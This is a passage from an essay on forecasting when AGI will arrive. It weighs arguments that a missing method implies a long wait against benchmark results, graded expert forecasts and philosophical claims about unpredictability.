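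Benson-Tilsen made this point in reply to the researcher Carl Shulman, who had argued that AGI is unusually likely in the years when computing power grows fastest, because researchers are then passing quickly through the amounts that AGI might need. Benson-Tilsen replied that this holds only if every necessary input is growing, and the supply of exceptional thinkers isn't growing nearly as fast. He said that many new AI researchers are scaling up or varying existing ideas, and that extra people can barely speed up steps that must come one after another.

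He also warned against thinking that AGI needs only one more thing, such as memory or continual learning. A program that practises against itself, like AlphaZero, has a version of what children do when they play. But children's play is much richer, so a working example of "self-play" doesn't have everything people imagine when they use the word.

If he is right that many researchers are varying existing ideas, the field has searched for new ones less thoroughly than its size suggests. The failure to find any is then weaker evidence that none is easy to find. That failure is still a reason to expect slow progress, but only if the search stays this narrow.

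A fixed order of steps sets a minimum date only if each step takes a minimum time. Suppose AGI needs three more ideas, and people need at least two years to absorb each one before anyone can see the next. Then the third idea is at least four years away, however many researchers join. Benson-Tilsen gives no minimum time per step, and he calls his probabilities rough guesses. His argument therefore supports the wide spread of dates he gives, but it doesn't rule out an early date.

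The best reply to him is that AI could make researchers faster as well as more numerous. Nine extra mathematicians couldn't have started Wiles's work before Ribet finished, but if Ribet and Wiles had each worked ten times faster, the whole sequence would have taken about a year. Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagreed about whether AI can speed up the thinking itself or only the work around it.

### Data from outside AI research

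In late 2026, several people who accepted that AI was speeding up AI research still expected a long wait for AI that could do everything. By contrast, in November the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or beat the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. The group expected AI to surpass the best AI researchers first, and treated the remaining progress as more of the same kind of research.

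Tadepalli pointed out that people with longer timelines usually reject that last step. They think AI that excels at AI research might still have to wait for data from other kinds of work. METR's report on Anthropic measured progress in AI research, so it couldn't settle this question. Tadepalli found such a delay plausible but said he hadn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

A missing method can be evidence of a long lead time if developing it requires slow feedback. An AI researcher can often find out within hours whether a change to a model has helped, but a company may wait a year to learn whether a new strategy worked, and a doctor may wait five to learn whether a treatment prevented a disease. If an AI system needed several rounds of feedback like that, better programming would not shorten the wait. To estimate a date, though, we would have to specify which jobs need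 slow feedback, how many rounds they need, and how much of the data people already have.

The best reply is that people learn these jobs in a few years from little experience. A superhuman AI researcher might well find a way for AI to learn from as little. Thousands of copies of an AI could also gather experience at once, and most professions already have records of past decisions. This reply assumes that AI can find a learning method that human researchers haven't, but the AI Futures Project's forecast already assumes an AI that is better at research than any human.

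Companies aren't waiting for that researcher before they collect the data either. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) was surprised by how many firms now sell AI companies practice tasks for training their models, some with revenues above $100 million or even $1 billion. Many researchers told him that a lot of the tasks they buy are bad, though he thought much of this could be fixed. So some of the delay Tadepalli describes has probably started already, and a forecaster should count only what remains.

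### Faster engineering, the same kind of model

Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, made a different argument in October 2026. He often heard top researchers say that AI would soon be better than them at their jobs. He thought they were reacting to how quickly AI was improving at engineering. He agreed that within a few years models would be superhuman at running large groups of chips, and that this would make experiments far easier. But he didn't think it would make the models "dramatically different in nature".

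His reason is that the results of much of this engineering are easy to measure. An AI agent can see whether a change makes training faster or answers cheaper to produce, and can keep trying changes until one works. He expected AI to automate much of the research on the design and data of current kinds of models within two or three years. He was much less sure that models would become superhuman at economically valuable work outside mathematics and coding.

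This is a good reason not to assume that everything will speed up as much as engineering has, but it doesn't show how long the rest will take. Lambert doesn't say which idea would make models different in nature, or why nobody will find it soon. He also thinks that good ideas become more valuable when engineering takes less work. That makes him easier to answer, because someone with an unusual idea could test it in a week instead of persuading a company to spend a year on it. If Demski is right that AI research has lacked people more than ideas, the automation Lambert predicts would bring the missing idea sooner. Models also might not need to be different in nature to have most of the effects people care about.

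### Learning from a board game

Patel and many others think the main thing AI lacks is the ability to learn on the job. The research group Epoch AI built EBR-bench, a direct test of something close to this. Models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated card-based game obscure enough that they are unlikely to have memorised it in training. They can take notes, and they are told that only their last few games count.

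In July, Epoch AI published its first results in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). The models showed no improvement over as many as 30 games. An expert human completed 20 of the 21 objectives, and the models scored far lower. In the game, "fatigue" uses up a player's cards and ends the day. The expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and random play took 3.5, while two of the leading models took 2.1. They also tried very few of the possible decks of cards. Newer models scored a little better than those from a year before, but only because they started better. Epoch found no sign that they had become better at learning.

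Someone could have made a respectable case from this for a long wait, since the missing ability was clearly defined, humans had it, and a year of progress hadn't improved it. But few people had tried to fix the problem. Epoch had run only a few experiments with other set-ups, and thought that focused training might well raise the scores if companies made it a priority.

The scores rose within three months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts, according to Epoch AI's staff page *Benjamin Ou*. It did this by exploiting one very powerful card, as the best human player had, and Epoch then banned the card. The early December version of Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that frontier models do better on average than the median human and occasionally match the best humans, though the comparison includes only thirteen people who finished.

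A higher score could still mean only that models play better from the start. So Epoch also compares a model's score after eight practice games with its score after none. In July, practice either made no measurable difference or lowered scores. By October, it helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives in one version of the test, and other leading models two or three more.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, another test of learning in unfamiliar games, rose even faster. It has 135 small games with no instructions and no stated goals, and people can solve all of them. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to the blogger ddxgz. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that a model could beat a level without learning how the game worked. Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with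 OpenAI's own. OpenAI's software let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard software discarded it, so part of what looked like an inability to learn was due to lost memory.

People who expect a long wait can still reasonably reply that ten games of a few hours each are much less than a year in a job. Epoch found that giving models 18 games instead of 10 made little difference, which suggests that they soon stop improving. The models learn by writing notes to themselves, and an outside audit in July found those notes full of contradictions and irrelevant stories. Note-taking may turn out to be like AlphaZero's self-play, a useful but limited version of what people have in mind. But this reply concerns a harder task than the one models were failing in July, and a forecaster who makes it should say what result on that harder task would change their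 mind.

### Turning "we don't know how" into a forecast

Someone who hears "we don't know how to do it" can ask five questions:

- **What is missing?** The answer should be something a test could detect. "It doesn't improve after ten games" is much more useful than "it doesn't really learn".
- **Why is it needed?** A law of physics is a stronger reason than the way people happen to do the task. The forecaster should also say how likely it is that some other route would work.
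- **Who has looked?** It matters how many different approaches they tried, which tools they had, and whether they would have told anyone if they had succeeded.
- **What would show progress?** The forecaster should name a result in advance, and say how much sooner the date would become if it appeared.
- **What must follow the discovery?** The forecaster should list the work, give its minimum length, and leave out whatever people can do beforehand.

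Even rough answers can produce a forecast. Suppose someone is 80% sure that X needs method M, gives M a 5% chance of being found in any given year, and thinks X would then take four years to build. If X does need M, somebody has to find M in the first six years for X to arrive within ten, which has a 26% chance. If X doesn't need M, the forecaster gives it a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives X about a 29% chance of arriving within ten years. Different answers change the forecast as follows.

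| Answers | Chance of X within ten years |
|---|---|
| As above | 29% |
| X certainly needs M | 26% |
| M has a 1% chance of being found each year | 13% |
| X takes nine years to build | 12% |
| All three changes | 1% |

Each change alone still leaves X with at least a 10% chance of arriving within the decade. To get down to 1%, the forecaster has to be certain that there is no other route, have good evidence that M is very hard to find, and know of nine years' work that nobody can start early or shorten.

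## How forecasts about AI's missing abilities turned out

A claim that AI won't gain a missing ability soon is a forecast that people can eventually check. Most forecasts of AGI itself haven't reached their dates yet, but many forecasts about smaller feats have. In his fire alarm essay, Yudkowsky described trying to get a few forecasts of this smaller kind from experts.

### The least impressive feat

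At a conference, most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky then asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than the panel had spoken about the coming decades. They named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a high score on Winograd schemas.

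A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to say what "it" refers to, and changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. Grammar alone doesn't help, as with Bar-Hillel's box in the pen. Guessing scores about 50%, and the best programs at the time scored 50% to 60%. The panellist was confident that no program would reach 80% or 90% within two years, whatever techniques people used.

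Both forecasts were right. A paper reported about 70% on Winograd schemas within months, but nobody had reached 80% when the two years ended around the start of 2019. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71% that February. In July, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI reached 90% by giving a language model extra training on similar puzzles. The dishwasher took much longer. In early 2026, the company Figure released a video of its robot emptying and reloading one without human control, though the video doesn't show how often the robot fails.

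The panellists did know something about the next two years. But they chose both feats as safely out of reach, and one took about two and a half years while the other took about nine. If they had used the same knowledge of the field to predict "not within ten years", they would have been wrong about both.

### Forty-four years or a hundred and twenty-one

Katja Grace and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 44 years. They asked another group, chosen at random, the same question about every occupation instead of every task, and that forecast reached 50% in 121 years.

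Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for all occupations shouldn't be later than the date for all tasks. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. The respondents asked about occupations had first given dates for four specific ones, and then for one they expected to be especially hard to automate. To be consistent, they had to give a still later date for all occupations. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, the dates were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, so the gap was still about seventy years.

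If rewording the question can move the answer by seventy years, the respondents probably didn't base their forecasts on a detailed idea of what was missing and how long it would take to find. Such unstable forecasts are equally weak evidence for long and short timelines.

The same researchers did better at forecasting specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the survey's 32 milestones six years later and concluded that, overall, they had got the pace of progress "just right". Researchers surveyed in 2022 did worse. ChatGPT could write simple Python code by the end of that year, but according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, they hadn't expected AI to do so until about 2027.

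### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasters made unusually clear predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In late 2021 Yudkowsky argued with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts gave this an average chance of 8.6%, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, gave it 2.3%. The experts' median date for a gold medal was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035.

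In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this result twice the probability that Christiano had, and about seven times the probability that the superforecasters had. That should make us trust Yudkowsky's forecasts a little more, but only a little, because Christiano had given the result an 8% chance, and events with an 8% chance do happen. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, and both systems failed to solve it.

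AI systems won the gold medal with a different method from the one many people were working on. A well-known challenge announced in 2019 asked for an AI that wrote its proofs in Lean, and in 2024 a Google DeepMind system that mostly worked this way came one point short of gold. The systems that won gold in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary English. Anyone who had estimated the date only from progress in Lean would have been following the wrong method, although in this case their estimate would have been nearly right.

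### Eighteen months of scorecards

Several forecasters have since graded larger sets of predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared different groups' expectations with what happened over the previous eighteen months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies had expected it slightly too soon. When those leaders promised something within six months, a forecast of six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

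Todd included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on a test of competitive programming by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% by the end of 2025.

His ranking of the groups doesn't hold for every question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked what length of software task, by METR's measure, AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median superforecaster said 3.5 hours, the median expert 3.4 and the public 3. According to Todd, AI had reached three hours by April, so all three groups were probably too low. Superforecasters also gave the earliest date for AI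 managing eight-hour tasks, 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

Forecasts of slow change did well on the wider economy. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one.

Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted at the start of 2025 where AI would be by the end of the year. The respondents were not typical, since half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and most had found the survey through an AI newsletter or its social media posts.

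| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The opening scores make the forecasters look better than they were, because OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model that already scored 24% on FrontierMath, around the time the survey opened. The forecasts were still good. People who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

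The forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, where scores stalled near 80%. Some had reasoned, sensibly, that companies were competing hard on it and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the middle of the range. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together bring in $16 billion a year in revenue, far below the actual figure of $30.4 billion.

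An earlier analysis for Open Philanthropy found a similar mix of errors in a tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting website Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and other indirect measures.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed of the graded forecasts, also predicted especially fast progress. It described step by step how AI might become superhuman during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about eighteen months. By July, with more data, they put the pace at about 75%.

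In the scenario, AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model actually scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The graph published with the scenario contained an error, so either of two curves could count as the prediction for the length of coding tasks AI can do. That length was on schedule according to one curve and grew at two-thirds of the predicted pace according to the other.

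The writers had described 2027 as the most likely single year, and their medians were later, so the 65% figure doesn't show that their timelines were a third too short. If a forecaster thinks delays are more likely to be long than short, the most likely year comes before the median, and we should expect events to run somewhat behind a scenario built around that year.

### Forecasts that came too early

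Some of the most eminent people in AI have expected its missing abilities far too soon. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists several examples. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took thirty-nine. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". In 1967 Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. The archive also includes a quote from a 1970 magazine article in which he promises a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky later said he had been misquoted.

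In these forecasts, researchers reversed the missing-method argument, expecting success soon because they thought they already had the method. Simon and Newell had written programs that could prove theorems in logic, and in 1958 they announced that there were already machines that think, learn and create. They thought they needed only to extend their method, but they had just part of one, for a kind of problem with exact rules. Their case, like that of the fusion researchers of the 1950s, shows that people can be confident they know how to do something decades before they succeed.

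Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of scans. Neural networks had become good at reading many kinds of scans, so he was right that the method would work. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and hospitals need someone to take responsibility for the result.

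In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed. In October 2025 Amodei said it was already true within Anthropic and at some of its customers. He was wrong if he meant all the code that people write for work, as most listeners assumed, but roughly right if he meant only his own company, which employs a few thousand of the people best placed to use AI.

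The ledger also lists as missed Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Of the five forecasts it has settled, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. We can't infer that four in five fast forecasts fail, because the ledger records the predictions that got the most attention, and people get attention by predicting something startling. We can't calculate a failure rate from the archive either, because it lists no forecasts that came true.

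A commenter under Todd's article *The case for AGI by 2030* wrote that company leaders competing for investment almost have to give the shortest timelines they can. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the future of AI at Cambridge, gave Fortune a more charitable explanation: people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the companies investing in them. If so, leaders' and academics' forecasts differ partly because the two groups already disagreed about whether a method is missing when they chose where to work.

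### The revisions of November 2026

Many forecasters changed their dates for AGI during 2026, but none of the new dates has arrived yet. In 2025, most of the forecasters FutureSearch tracked had moved their dates later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed a date moved it earlier.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are the best documented. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put his median at November 2027 and Lifland's at January 2030. Lifland gave a one in ten chance that it would happen after October 2070.

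In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts much more, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all thought it likely that in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it before 2029. In the same update, the group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything by the end of 2027. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

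Lifland and colleagues relied most on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. They then extended several trends, such as the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic, and got dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Their forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, but Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence for it. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and a figure of 1.3 would remove much of the reason for the revision.

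The update also shows a problem with the group's model. In August, even the most aggressive version put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November below 4%. The group listed possible reasons but was not sure which was right. Such a bad failure within three months is a reason to bring the forecast dates forward, but also to trust the new dates less. The forecast about top experts also faces the difficulty Tadepalli raised, that AI may need data from outside AI research.

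Anthropic has made a forecast with an earlier date, saying that it expects "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to infer part of what this means, because Anthropic's descriptions leave some important aspects unclear. People may therefore disagree about whether the forecast came true, even after the date has passed.

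### What the slow forecasters were relying on

Most of the forecasts that turned out too slow can't help us test the missing-method argument, because the forecasters gave no reasons or gave different ones. Here are some forecasts whose reasons we know.

| Forecast | Reason for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No score of 80% on Winograd schemas within two years | Recent scores of 50% to 60% | Right |
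| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 (Todd) | A compromise between a slow trend and a fast one | Far too low |
| 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025 | The test looked hard, and companies might not report high scores | Too low |
| 30% chance of a "high" weapons-risk rating for OpenAI's models in 2025 | Models couldn't devise truly new threats | It happened |
| 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027 (Todd) | Partly, models might lack genuinely new insights | It happened in 2026 |

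Todd attributed most of his errors to misjudging trends, and neither of the mistakes he described involved a missing method. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

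Cotra's forecasts failed in a similar way. She came third out of 421 people in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at coding tasks that take a person 24 hours, up from about five hours. Within weeks she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* for Planned Obsolescence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to manage tasks about four times as long as METR's figure when the results were easy to check, but the actual factor was about twenty. Both had expected AI to improve quickly, but they underestimated how quickly.

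Some long timelines assume that nothing important is missing. In 2020 Cotra estimated when computers would be powerful enough to train a transformative AI with roughly the methods people already had, and got a median of about 2050. Davidson's later version of the model moved the date from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that even 2043 now feels late. If these dates prove too late, the error will be in the estimates of how fast computing and algorithms improve.

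A few forecasts did rest on a missing ability. Forecasters who doubted that OpenAI would raise its weapons-risk rating argued that models couldn't invent a truly new biological or chemical threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that. But a high rating didn't require that ability. OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered helping someone with basic training make a known kind of weapon, and models became able to do that.

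Todd's forecast about mathematics is a clearer example. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new insight. Even so, his 7% estimate was optimistic compared with a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years after that survey. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that something like this was coming, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

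In 2023, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote about a puzzle that was easy for people and hard for LLMs. It asked for a list of 20 words with particular patterns of repetition. Taylor expected that by 2025 models might solve that exact puzzle but would probably still fail at something similar. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the forecast false and explains that Taylor underestimated progress, especially from models trained to reason.

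These cases show that informed people can correctly point to an ability AI seems to lack, and a year or two later AI can do the thing they thought required it. As with the stories about flight, they can't show how often that happens, because correct forecasts of "not yet" get less attention. For example, Benson-Tilsen's forecast about mathematical concepts has held up so far.

These failures are also less independent than they seem. If ten independent forecasts each have an even chance of being too low, all ten will be too low about once in a thousand times, but this rises to half the time if they all depend on whether one trend speeds up. Progress sped up after 2024, and that one change made forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue too low together. Another period could produce a run of forecasts that are too high, as the decades after 1965 did.

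Nearly all of these forecasts covered less than three years. A person can underestimate next year's benchmark scores and still be right that AGI is thirty years away, if benchmarks measure the wrong thing. The people who argued this in 2025 have not yet been proven wrong about AGI. But AI has already achieved several feats, such as solving a famous open problem, whose absence they might have cited as evidence that AGI was distant. They now have to say which remaining feat AI can't achieve without the method they think is missing.

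## Does not knowing favour any date?

Some people avoid naming such a feat by saying that nobody can foresee what researchers will discover. Bouchard did this at the end of the exchange with Byrnes, citing the physicist David Deutsch. The argument predates Deutsch and much of it is right, but it doesn't favour a late date over an early one.

### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories, such as Marxism, that claim to foretell the course of history. An essay in Mises Wire reduces it to three steps:

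1. The growth of knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper defended the second step by arguing that no scientist or computer can work out its own discoveries in advance. Anyone who had worked one out would already have made it.

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with an imagined conversation in the Old Stone Age. Someone predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and by describing the rim, the spokes and the hub, the speaker invents it. MacIntyre concluded that people can't predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept.

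But the speaker got the date right, because the wheel was invented within ten years. It was invented within minutes, since describing it in full meant inventing it. The speaker could instead have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads, without saying how. Even knowing the exact day of the invention wouldn't have helped the speaker think of a wheel.

People often make forecasts like this about inventions. An invention has to be new to get a patent, so nobody in 2016 could have listed everything the US Patent Office would patent by 2024. But anyone who looked up the recent figures could have predicted roughly 300,000 patents a year, and the actual numbers stayed between about 300,000 and 360,000. The date of one invention is much harder to predict than an annual total. Rates can also change suddenly, as the rate at which famous mathematical problems were solved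 did in 2026.

Deutsch objected to the probabilities too. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he contrasted the future of civilisation with Russian roulette, where a player doesn't know whether the gun will fire but does know the possible outcomes and the chance of each. The future of civilisation depends on knowledge that people haven't created yet, so according to Deutsch we don't know its possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities.

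For a question about dates, though, we can list the outcomes: AGI arrives in 2027, in 2028, in some later year, or never. Deutsch is right that nobody can calculate the chances the way a Russian roulette player can by counting the chambers. A forecaster who says "20%" reports a degree of belief, which others can check against the results of many such forecasts. The people who forecast AI's 2025 test scores didn't know which improvements would produce them, yet several of their median forecasts were close.

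Popper also allowed for some forecasting. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his caveat that social scientists can still predict what will happen under given conditions. He ruled out predicting history only so far as it is "influenced by the growth of our knowledge". The journalist Samuel Brittan read him more broadly. In a review that the publisher Routledge quotes, he wrote that Popper's book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

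The date of AGI depends on new knowledge. But even if Brittan is right about it, the argument counts against late dates as much as early ones, as Deutsch's version did when Bouchard used it.

### From "we can't tell" to "not soon"

In 2023 Scott Alexander named a similar mistake in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The safe uncertainty fallacy is arguing that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander wrote that people had done this for years with AI timelines, and that when you have no idea when something will happen, "sometimes the answer turns out to be 'soon'". His example was GPT-4, which he said "sort of" qualified as an AGI. That was generous, since GPT-4 was much worse than people at many mental tasks, but it did arrive sooner than most people had expected.

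Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, whose 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* argued that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of a radical technology. When printing began, Cowen noted, nobody had any real idea of the changes it would bring. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI and considered all specific scenarios "pretty unlikely". He called human extinction "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

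Cowen expected a lot of bad disruption from AI, but thought the good would considerably outweigh it. He supported research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, and had funded some of it. For most of their lives, Americans had been fairly safe and had seen little radical new technology. Cowen's main reason for going ahead was that he thought this was ending whatever they decided about AI, so they would face the uncertainty anyway and might as well get the benefits. None of Alexander's three attempts to reconstruct Cowen's case includes this argument.

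Alexander's criticism does apply to the phrase "a distant possibility". He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might want to kill everyone, study us, convert us to their religion, buy uranium or do dozens of other things. We can't conclude from the length of this list that the chance of their killing everyone is about 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely and anyone could lower the figure by adding more harmless ones.

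The same mistake can make a timeline too long. A sceptic may go through the proposed routes to AGI and correctly find that each will probably fail. If there are twenty independent routes and each has a 3% chance of working within a decade, the chance that at least one works is 46%. Real routes overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far higher than 3%. Similarly, AGI may be unlikely to arrive in any given year even if it will probably arrive within thirty years.

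People also turn uncertainty into a long timeline by putting the burden of proof on the other side. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten was not convinced that LLMs could become AGI, and wrote that until we understand how the human mind works "we can forget about AGI". Another reader called "not convinced" a case of "null hypothesis football", in which people assume the risk is zero until somebody convinces them otherwise. Cowen later made the milder demand that people who fear AI will destroy mankind offer a more convincing case, according to the summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023).

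It's reasonable to ask for a better argument before accepting a forecast, but a lack of proof that AGI is near doesn't show that it is far away, or vice versa. No forecast is the default that everyone has to accept until somebody disproves it.

Complete ignorance doesn't favour any date either. Alexander suggested that if you know nothing at all about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a 50% chance. This works for a single statement but not for a series of dates. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2035 and, for the same reason, a 50% chance by 2075 is giving it no chance of arriving in the forty years between.

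We could instead treat all waiting times as equally likely, but there is more than one way to do that. We could give every year the same chance. Or we could give every doubling of the wait the same chance, so that a wait of one to two years is as likely as a wait of ten to twenty.

| What is equally likely | Longest wait allowed | Chance of arrival within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 1,000 years | 1% |
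| Every year | 100 years | 10% |
| Every doubling, from one year up | 1,000 years | 33% |
| Every doubling, from one year up | 100 years | 50% |

All four forecasters could say they have no idea when it will happen, yet one gives a chance fifty times higher than another. The differences come entirely from how they describe their ignorance. To choose between the rows, they need evidence, such as how long people have already tried or how fast the field is moving.

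### "We know how, so it's near"

People with short timelines can make the opposite mistake. Some expect X soon because they think they already have the method, as Simon and Newell did, and others because they can't see anything in the way. Both groups assume they would know about any remaining obstacles.

In *Reflections* (January 2025), Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Time's report on the post quoted OpenAI's traditional definition of AGI as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Near the start of the post, Altman also wrote that there was "still so much we don't know". The two statements are compatible, because a company can know which approach to take without knowing everything it will encounter. But the second is a reason not to read the first as a prediction of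 when AGI will arrive.

Many people did hear it as one, or something close. Two weeks later, Altman was trying to calm rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*. The AI Forecast Ledger marks his forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as missed.

Altman did better with a narrower goal. In October 2025 he said OpenAI aimed to have an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026. That month he announced that the company had one, the reporter Ana Maria Constantin wrote in *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (2026). Altman was judging his own company's work, and "intern" is a loose standard, but OpenAI had evidently known roughly how to take that step. This is some evidence that the company can plan a year ahead, though an intern-level assistant is far from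 a system that outperforms people at most valuable work.

Even when people know how to do something, they tend to underestimate how long it will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Roger Buehler and his colleagues asked university students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to take 34 days but took 55.5, according to an episode of Freakonomics. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as it possibly could, they predicted only 49 days.

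An essay on Read the Sequences reports that people asked for a "realistic" plan imagine much the same thing as people asked for the best case. The usual remedy is to base the estimate on how long similar jobs took instead of on the steps of the job being planned.

A forecaster who takes this seriously should lengthen most plans. If a company says it needs three years to turn a known method into a product, and it underestimates by the same proportion as the students did, it will need about five. That correction is useful, but it is far too small to turn three years into thirty. The students also had a big advantage over anyone building AGI, because other people had written theses before.

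### Do difficulties and ingenuity cancel out?

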